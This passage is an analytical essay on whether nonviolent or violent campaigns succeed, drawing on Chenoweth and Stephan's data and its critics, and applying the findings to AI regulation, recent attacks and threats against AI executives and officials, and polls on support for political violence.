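The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of almost 34%, because a campaign can remove a ruler without the country becoming a democracy. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, for example, but the army took power two years later.

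### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth's research is also the source of the 3.5% rule, which holds that no government has survived a challenge from 3.5% of its population at a campaign's peak. Articles such as Robson's *The '3.5% rule'* (2019), which said that campaigns above this threshold had never failed, helped make the rule popular with activists.

The rule counts people who take part in a campaign's largest event. It doesn't count everyone who agrees with the campaign, signs a petition or attends a smaller march at some other time. For the United States, with about 340 million people, the number is:

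340 million × 0.035 = 11.9 million

By comparison, the average peak since 2010, 1.3% of the population, would be about 4.4 million Americans.

The 3.5% rule has at least one exception. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) acknowledges that the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though over 6% of the population joined it. Campaigns also don't need to reach 3.5% to succeed, and most successful nonviolent ones never did.

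Even without Bahrain, a perfect record would have proved less than it seemed to, because few campaigns get so large. Suppose 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won. If the true chance of success were 86%, all 20 would still win about 5% of the time:

0.86²⁰ = 0.05

Chenoweth warns activists against using the 3.5% figure as a target. It describes what happened in past campaigns, and a campaign that gets 3.5% of people to march without building wider support may not do as well as those did. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, Chenoweth calls mass participation "the tip of the iceberg", because many more people usually support a movement than march with it. People may also join a campaign because it already seems likely to win, in which case a large crowd is partly a sign of coming success. The rule is about governments falling, so 11.9 million is not an estimate of how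 many marchers it would take to get an AI law passed.

### Failed campaigns that nobody recorded

Researchers may be missing many nonviolent campaigns that failed. Historians record successful revolutions whatever their methods, and they usually record failed rebellions that kill thousands. But if police arrest the leaders of a peaceful movement in its first month, few people outside the country may hear of it. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study.

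The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq argued in 2015 that the dataset had left out 13 campaigns in Latin America. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reports that 11 of them were nonviolent and that only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign. In 2020, Alexei Anisin made the broader criticism that the dataset omits both failed nonviolent revolutions and many successful violent ones.

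A rough calculation shows how many failures would have to be missing to close the gap. For every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the original data, 53 succeeded. For those 53 to be only 26% of all nonviolent campaigns, the total would have to be:

53 ÷ 0.26 = 204

In other words, researchers would have to have missed 104 failures for every 100 campaigns they found, without missing any violent failures. That seems unlikely, although nobody knows how many small movements governments have crushed. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar test, recalculating the rates as if half of the violent campaigns had been failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still didn't have a higher success rate.

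### How fragile the statistics are

The simple success rates don't account for differences between the countries and governments that campaigns faced. Chenoweth and Stephan used regression to adjust for these differences, but the regression evidence is much weaker.

Dworschak repeated the book's eight main regressions. The effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them, although the book's table had marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

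Dworschak then tested the most detailed of the regressions that found a significant effect. It used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because information was missing for the rest. He added failed nonviolent campaigns, based on real ones the regression had left out, and found that adding just one usually made the result insignificant.

That is less damaging than it sounds, because the result was barely significant to begin with. The regression estimated that nonviolence multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.9 (a slight disadvantage) to 7.4. One more failure can make such a result lose statistical significance without changing the estimate much. These 134 campaigns can't show whether nonviolence had a large effect or none.

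The same regression also held the number of participants constant. If nonviolence works mainly by attracting more people, this removes much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. When Dworschak left out the number of participants, the estimated advantage of nonviolence grew, and it took more missing failures to overturn it. But the advantage could then have been due to some other, unmeasured factor. The three regressions in the book that used all 323 campaigns also showed a clear advantage for nonviolence.

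In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that the book had misreported some results in its own favour, and that reasonable changes to the regressions could overturn others. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolence has a large advantage, but stress that they found no evidence that it backfires.

Chenoweth and Stephan published a new list of corrections and corrected tables in April 2026. The title of their August working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, shows that they stand by their main conclusion.

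### Whether easier struggles attract nonviolent methods

Comparing success rates might be misleading even with a complete list of campaigns, because people may protest peacefully when they think the government is weak or the army is sympathetic, and take up arms when that seems hopeless. Nonviolent campaigns would then succeed more often even if the method made no difference.

This could explain the whole gap. Suppose, for example, that 65% of campaigns in easier struggles succeed and 15% in harder ones, whatever methods they use.

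| | In easier struggles | In harder struggles | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nonviolent campaigns | 76 | 24 | 53% |
| 100 violent campaigns | 22 | 78 | 26% |

The overall rates match the real ones exactly, yet no campaign in the example would have gained anything by changing its methods.

Chenoweth rejects this explanation. Most governments that face a mass movement respond with force, and nonviolent campaigns still did better after Chenoweth and Stephan accounted for the type of regime, its use of repression and its military strength. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) emphasises the book's related finding that nonviolent campaigns were just as likely to succeed against repressive regimes as against milder ones.

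These replies make the example less plausible, but they don't rule out a weaker version of it. A dictator may be brutal and well armed but also old, ill or unpopular with the generals. Protesters might know this, but it is not in the dataset. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to solve this problem with a statistical technique that needs factors, such as the level of democracy, that affect a campaign's chances of success only through its methods. Dworschak objects that democracy probably also affects those chances directly, and Crabtree and Holbein call the technique's assumptions implausible.

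Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) reports a study led by Ilker Kalin that found nonviolent movements also tend to succeed more quickly. This finding can't settle the question either, since easier struggles should also end sooner.

East Timor is a useful comparison because armed and peaceful resistance faced the same occupier. But the Cold War ended soon after the peaceful protests began, and Western governments then had less reason to support Suharto.

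Nonviolence seems to help some groups more than others. Borbáth and Dollbaum describe research by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often when they came from excluded or minority ethnic groups. One possible reason is that other people see a minority's protest as more threatening than the same protest by the majority.

### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

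Chenoweth reports that about 40% of the campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that count as nonviolent had a violent fringe. In Egypt in 2011, most protesters were unarmed and peaceful, but some fought the police with stones and burned down police stations.

In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argue that researchers should study this "unarmed collective violence" separately, because it is neither peaceful protest nor armed rebellion. Using data on 103 non-democracies, they found that riots between 1990 and 2004 were associated with moves towards political freedom. Anisin (2021), in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, also treats unarmed violence as a separate category and describes ways it could help a campaign succeed.

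In Chenoweth's figures, by contrast, nonviolent movements with some fringe violence, such as street fights with police, have tended to do worse than those that kept to nonviolence. Chenoweth argues that the violence gives the government an excuse for harsher repression and makes it harder for the movement to present its members as innocent victims.

Both sides have difficulty establishing cause and effect. A huge uprising is more likely to include riots because more people are on the streets, and it is also more likely to win, so riots could seem to help even if the movement won because of its size. But police violence can both provoke riots and defeat a movement, which would make riots look more harmful than they are. Wasow's research on the 1960s, which used rain to address this kind of problem, found that violent protests reduced votes for the Democrats, but that was in a democracy with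 competitive elections.

### Whether terrorism achieves political aims

Terrorist groups are usually much smaller than the armed campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data. Researchers disagree about whether terrorism works, largely because they define success differently.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. The groups had 42 policy aims between them, such as ending an occupation or replacing a government, and achieved three (7%). Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worse than those that mostly attacked soldiers. Abrahms suggests that people judge a group's aims by its actions, so when a group attacks civilians, its victims conclude that it wants to destroy them and that there is no point in compromise.

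The 7% has no comparison group, and many of the 42 aims were so ambitious that the groups might have failed with any method. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Virginia Page Fortna compared rebels who used terrorism in civil wars between 1989 and 2004 with rebels who didn't. Those who used it were less likely to achieve their larger political aims, whether by winning the war or through a peace agreement. But their wars lasted longer, so terrorism may help a group survive even if it doesn't help it win. Rebels who are already losing may also be more likely to turn to terrorism, which would make it look less effective than it is.

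Two studies found that terrorism can bring limited gains. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas found that in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels, and offered them more concessions, when the rebels had carried out more terrorist attacks. This is compatible with Fortna's result, because a government can negotiate or make concessions and still deny the rebels what they are fighting for.

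*Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), by Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, compares public opinion and voting in parts of Israel that suffered different numbers of Palestinian attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but beyond a certain number of attacks the effect reversed. Voters in the affected areas also moved towards right-wing parties, while those parties became more willing to compromise. Gould and Klor did not test whether peaceful methods would have achieved more. They also measured attitudes and votes, which can change without the government giving up territory.

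### What happens after an assassination

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) uses attempts to kill national leaders as a natural experiment. It compares about 250 serious attempts since 1875, of which 59 killed the leader. Whether a bullet hits or misses by a few centimetres may be only luck, so the countries where the leader survived can show roughly what would have happened in the others if the attempt had failed.

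After an autocrat was assassinated, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on a country's institutions. One likely reason is that democracies have rules for replacing a leader, and the new leader usually keeps most of the laws.

Jones and Olken measured changes in institutions and in wars, not whether the assassin got what he wanted. Someone who kills a dictator to install another one has failed if the country becomes more democratic. Their comparison also leaves out the harm an attempt can do whether or not the leader dies, which may include arrests and repression. More than three quarters of the serious attempts didn't kill the leader.

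| Study | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Abrahms | A group achieves one of its policy aims | 3 of 42 aims achieved |
| Fortna | Rebels win or get a peace agreement | Less likely for rebels who use terrorism |
| Thomas | A government negotiates or makes concessions | More likely after more attacks |
| Gould and Klor | Israelis become more willing to give up territory | More likely, until attacks pass a threshold |
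| Jones and Olken | Institutions change after a leader's death | More likely in autocracies, no detectable effect in democracies |

None of these studies covers attacks on private companies or their staff. The closest comparison for a campaign in a democracy is probably the finding on elected leaders, which gives no reason to think that killing them changes how a country is governed.

### Why these rates don't apply to regulation

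Chenoweth and Stephan's dataset leaves out campaigns to change a policy. It excludes the US civil rights movement and anti-war campaigns, according to the slides for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), which also state that the project does not establish a formula for success. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns since 1900 have addressed subjects such as labour rights, the environment and holding companies to account. The dataset excludes them because comparable figures aren't widely available, not because they matter less.

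A campaign for safety tests on AI models could be easier to win than a revolution, because a government can agree to the tests and stay in power. It could also be harder, since few people will go on strike over testing rules, while millions may risk their lives to remove a dictator. The figure for violent campaigns is even less relevant because it comes mostly from wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of threats or arson in a country at peace.

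The mechanisms don't carry over neatly to AI policy either. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey orders to shoot, but a legislature that refuses to regulate AI doesn't depend on soldiers. The nearest equivalents to a defection, neither of which appears in the data, might be engineers who refuse to work on a dangerous system or legislators who break with their party, as a few Republicans did over the ban on state AI laws.

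A group that wants AI companies to undergo audits therefore can't take 53% as its chance of success. A similar count of campaigns for new regulations in democracies, including all that failed, would be a better guide.

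## Violence against the AI industry and public support for it

A few people have attacked or threatened AI executives, company staff and local officials since late 2025. These cases are far too few for the kind of statistical analysis that Chenoweth and Stephan used. News reports also tend to group attacks with threats and angry posts, and some treat prosecutors' allegations as proven.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

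Fortune (2026) reports that in November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them. The man had belonged to Stop AI, the group whose members had blocked the company's doors. Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). Four days later, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors at OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down, according to the Associated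 Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt at Altman's home or the headquarters.

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters. He faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and two federal charges concerning explosives and an unregistered gun. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and a judge later refused bail, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a hearing on 8 July, when the charges were still unproven, the court set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

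The two sides mainly disagree about the defendant's state of mind. Prosecutors say he spent weeks planning to kill Altman. The defence says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, and one of his lawyers called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The court may find some truth in both accounts, since a seriously ill person can still plan for weeks.

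Police were also looking into whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call alone doesn't show that she knew about any attack.

A gunshot near Altman's home on 12 April was probably not anti-AI violence, though some lists of such violence include it. Fox News (2026) reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun and that OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman.

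Around the same time, a man got into Anthropic's headquarters with an envelope that had an executive's name on it and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed", according to PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026). The same article wrongly describes Moreno-Gama as already on trial in July, so its other details may also be unreliable.

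| Date | Incident | Type | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI staff shelter in place | Threat | Clear |
| 6 April 2026 | Shots at Ron Gibson's home | Attack | Strong, because of the note |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home, then OpenAI's headquarters | Attack | Strong, though the charges are unproven |
| 12 April 2026 | Gunshot near Altman's home | Negligent discharge, according to police | None, according to OpenAI |
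| Spring 2026 | Man enters Anthropic's headquarters | Threat | Likely, but his motive is unclear |

Vandalism is more common and harder to interpret. People in San Francisco have protested Waymo's driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the hoods, which disables the cars but does little damage. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymos during protests against immigration raids. They may have objected to the cars' cameras, or the cars may simply have been nearby with no driver to intervene.

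Local officials face many more threats than attacks. The Soufan Center, which studies security and extremism, found that some of the most threatening language online was about local decisions on data centres. Most of the violent posts threatened buildings, but officials were often targets of abuse.

### Whether anti-AI violence is increasing

Two attacks within a week may not be the start of a trend, because small numbers vary a lot by chance. If attacks on the AI industry happened at random at a constant average rate of two a year, about one year in seven would have four or more.

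Researchers have already had this argument about left-wing and far-right violence in the US. In September 2025, Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that left-wing attacks in the country had outnumbered far-right ones for the first time in more than 30 years. They had counted five left-wing attacks and one far-right attack in the first half of the year. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, argued that the report had "fatal analytic flaws" and could encourage false beliefs about political violence. With totals that low, reclassifying two or three incidents could have changed the finding.

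In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. This is a sensible way to study a subject with so few cases, but the answer depends on which earlier causes are used for comparison, and most angry movements never produce terrorists.

### How campaigners, companies and governments responded

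Organisations that warn about AI quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group, but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. That is fewer than two a month, though the Soufan Center says he posted regularly. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous.

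Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman was more conciliatory, writing that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

It is hard to blame critics alone for frightening people, because in 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A warning can also be correct even if an unstable person acts on it. But critics have some responsibility for how they describe particular people, since calling an executive a murderer is more likely to encourage an attack than demanding safety tests.

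Companies have added protection for their executives, according to a PetaPixel headline. This makes attacks harder, but it also harms democracy, because peaceful critics have more trouble reaching executives who have more guards and make fewer public appearances. The Soufan Center cites an argument that attackers may turn to unprotected local officials as executives become better guarded. That may happen, but it can't explain the shooting at Gibson's home, which came four days before the attack on Altman's.

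The US attorney in San Francisco said the authorities would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism. US law has no general federal crime of domestic terrorism, so the term describes how seriously they take the attack, not the charges. Federal agencies have also been tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026), which summarises documents that Wired obtained. Police have good reason to investigate people who plan attacks, but "anti-tech extremism" is vague enough that agencies could also apply it to people who lawfully oppose a data centre. Some of those people might stop going to meetings if they thought the FBI was watching.

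### Why some people might turn to violence

One explanation is that people turn to violence when they think peaceful methods are useless. The Soufan Center found that people posting against AI were often frustrated with governments and companies that seemed indifferent, and angry about decisions they considered undemocratic. Few of the comments were violent, though the number was growing. The study looked at what people wrote online, so it can't show whether the same frustration motivated either attack.

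Better evidence comes from studies of other political causes. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed German students protesting against tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. People who thought their group could achieve something were more likely to favour ordinary protest, while those who doubted it tended to be more supportive of extreme action. These were correlations, and almost nobody surveyed had attacked anyone.

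Feeling powerless can't be enough to cause violence, because the feeling is so common. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of US adults, or about 150 million people, felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives. Powerlessness also explains the shooting in Indianapolis poorly. Peaceful opponents have had more success against data centres than against any other part of the AI industry, and in September 2025, before the shooting, they persuaded Google to withdraw a plan for one in Indianapolis. The attacker may not have known that, or may have cared only about the project that Gibson supported.

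Another possible explanation is the way the industry talks about AI. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion, and the opposite effect is just as plausible, since someone who is sure that nothing can stop AI might see no reason to risk prison trying. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see either a speech that calls AI inevitable or one that says the public can still decide, and then asking both groups for their views on violence.

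Belief in imminent extinction has the most direct evidence, but only from one person. According to the federal complaint, the document that police found on Moreno-Gama discussed "our impending extinction". The Soufan Center thinks his online posts show a progression from an interest in AI safety to support for martyrdom. If the defence is right about psychosis, illness may have mattered more than the belief, or changed how he acted on it.

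The belief that AI could cause human extinction doesn't lead to violence by itself. A person would also have to think that attacking an executive could prevent extinction, even though the company would replace them and its rivals would carry on. PauseAI's members, for example, share the fear of extinction and campaign for a treaty.

Hostility to technology is much older than AI companies. Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs because he thought industrial society was destroying human freedom. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) traces his influence on some anarchist and far-right groups, whose hostility to technology now extends to AI. It also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults.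 But a general distrust of institutions may cause both, in which case calming people's fears about AI would do little to reduce their support for violence.

### Why polls exaggerate support for political violence

Surveys have produced very different estimates of how many Americans support political violence. In 2023 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) found that 23% agreed that true patriots might have to resort to violence to save the country because things had gone so far off track. In September 2025, just after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, YouGov found that 11% thought violence could sometimes be justified to achieve political goals, while 72% said it never could.

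The University of California, Davis has run surveys on political violence since 2022. In the first, Garen Wintemute and colleagues found that about a third of Americans thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* describes support for political violence in the 2022 to 2024 surveys as high.

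These figures are so high partly because the questions are vague. "Violence" could mean shoving someone at a rally, resisting a foreign invasion or murdering a politician. PRRI's statement also includes a reason for violence, and someone might agree with it because they expect violence, not because they support it. More precise questions give lower estimates, as researchers explain in the Milwaukee Independent.

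Careless answers are another. Suppose 3% of the public truly support a violent act, and 100 of the 1,000 people in a survey click "support" or "oppose" at random. About 50 of those 100 will click "support", along with 27 of the 900 who are paying attention:

(50 + 27) ÷ 1,000 = 7.7%

The result is more than double the true figure. Careless answers would also raise the reported figure if support for violence were more common, but they would matter much less. A list of 17 aims makes the problem worse, because someone who clicks at random will almost certainly approve of violence for at least one of them. If the true figure for at least one aim were also 3%, the survey result would be 12.7%.

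In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and Clayton Nall tested whether vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate estimates of that support. In four experiments with 4,904 people, they described specific violent crimes, asked whether each was justified, and checked whether respondents could remember a basic detail of the description. Those who couldn't were much more likely to approve of the violence. With specific questions and attentive respondents, the median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier research. Nearly all respondents wanted the suspects charged.

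Excluding careless respondents might also exclude some people who really support violence. Westwood and colleagues allowed for this and found that, even under generous assumptions, true support was at most about 7%.

Approval of violence may be higher when people hate the victim. According to Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026), many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the person they think is doing the most harm to the country. This matters for AI because its best-known executives are unpopular. The closest comparison is probably the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. An Emerson College poll of 1,000 voters that month found that 17% considered the killer's actions acceptable, as did 41% of those aged 18 to 29. The sample included few young people, so the 41% figure is imprecise.

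| Survey | What it asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| UC Davis, 2022 | Violence for at least one of 17 political aims | About 33% |
| PRRI, 2023 | Patriots having to use violence to save the country | 23% |
| Emerson, 2024 | The killing of a health insurance executive | 17% |
| YouGov, 2025 | Violence to achieve political goals | 11% |
| Westwood and colleagues, 2022 | Specific crimes, with attentive respondents | 2.9% (median) |

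None of these questions mentioned AI. After the attack on Altman's home, the Soufan Center found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. People who post such messages are not a random sample, so counting the messages doesn't measure what share of the public agrees with them. A good poll would describe a specific act, such as setting fire to an AI executive's house, ask whether it was justified and whether the attacker should go to prison, and check that people had read the description. It should also ask about the same act against an executive in another industry, to find out whether support depends on the target working in AI.

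If 3% of US adults approve of a violent crime, that is about 8 million people, but very few of them ever commit one. Approval polls are therefore little help in predicting the number of attacks. Support may also be falling. A new paper listed in UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* reports a decrease in mid-2026, a few months after the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco.

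### Correcting exaggerated fears of the other side

People who think their opponents are ready to use violence may feel justified in using it first. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink, James Druckman and Robb Willer found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245% to 442%, across studies with 4,741 people.

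The researchers then told a randomly chosen group what the other party's supporters had actually said. This lowered people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to use it by 44% in another. Both were relative drops from a low starting point. A 34% drop, for example, would take someone's support from 10 to 6.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, support was still lower about a month later, which is unusual for a short message in a survey.

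Other researchers are less hopeful, including Nicholas Dias and colleagues, who published *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* in 2024. The people most likely to commit violence are also the least likely to believe a survey about their enemies or take part in one.

It isn't obvious who "the other side" would be in the case of AI. Executives might overestimate how many of their critics want to hurt them, and the accusations after the firebombing suggest that some executives do. Telling them the real figure could make them more willing to meet their critics. But someone who attacks an executive to prevent extinction isn't afraid of violence by the executive's supporters, so correcting their estimate of that violence wouldn't address their reason for attacking.

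### Whether attacks have changed AI policy

Neither attack has brought about what the attackers apparently wanted. OpenAI kept developing more powerful AI after the firebombing, and no government stopped it. Voters in dozens of places rejected data centres seven months after the Indianapolis shooting, but hundreds of local groups were already campaigning against them by the end of 2025, so the shooting isn't needed to explain the votes.

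Two failures are weak evidence on their own, since a method that worked 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Research on other political causes gives better reasons to expect violence to fail. Terrorist groups have a low success rate, and in experiments, violence by protesters made people more sympathetic to their opponents. The firebombing also helped those in the industry who wanted to portray critics as dangerous, and PauseAI had to spend time explaining 34 old forum messages.

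Violence against earlier technologies had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, won higher wages from some employers for a while, but in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm workers in southern England destroyed threshing machines. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that many farmers then avoided the machines for years. Those riots involved thousands of workers, and their neighbours often sympathised with them. A farmer could also easily go back to threshing by hand, whereas an AI company that gave up its most advanced models would lose its business to rivals.

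Threats might have more influence than attacks, because their effects are easier to hide. *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2024) found that more than 40% of state legislators had experienced threats or attacks in the previous three years, as had 18% of local officials in the previous year and a half. Some said that abuse had made them less willing to work on divisive subjects. A councillor who withdraws support for a data centre after an anonymous threatening call may blame traffic, and nobody would count the decision as a concession to violence. Supporters of a project can make threatening calls too, and a councillor who opposed it may then vote for it without revealing the threat.
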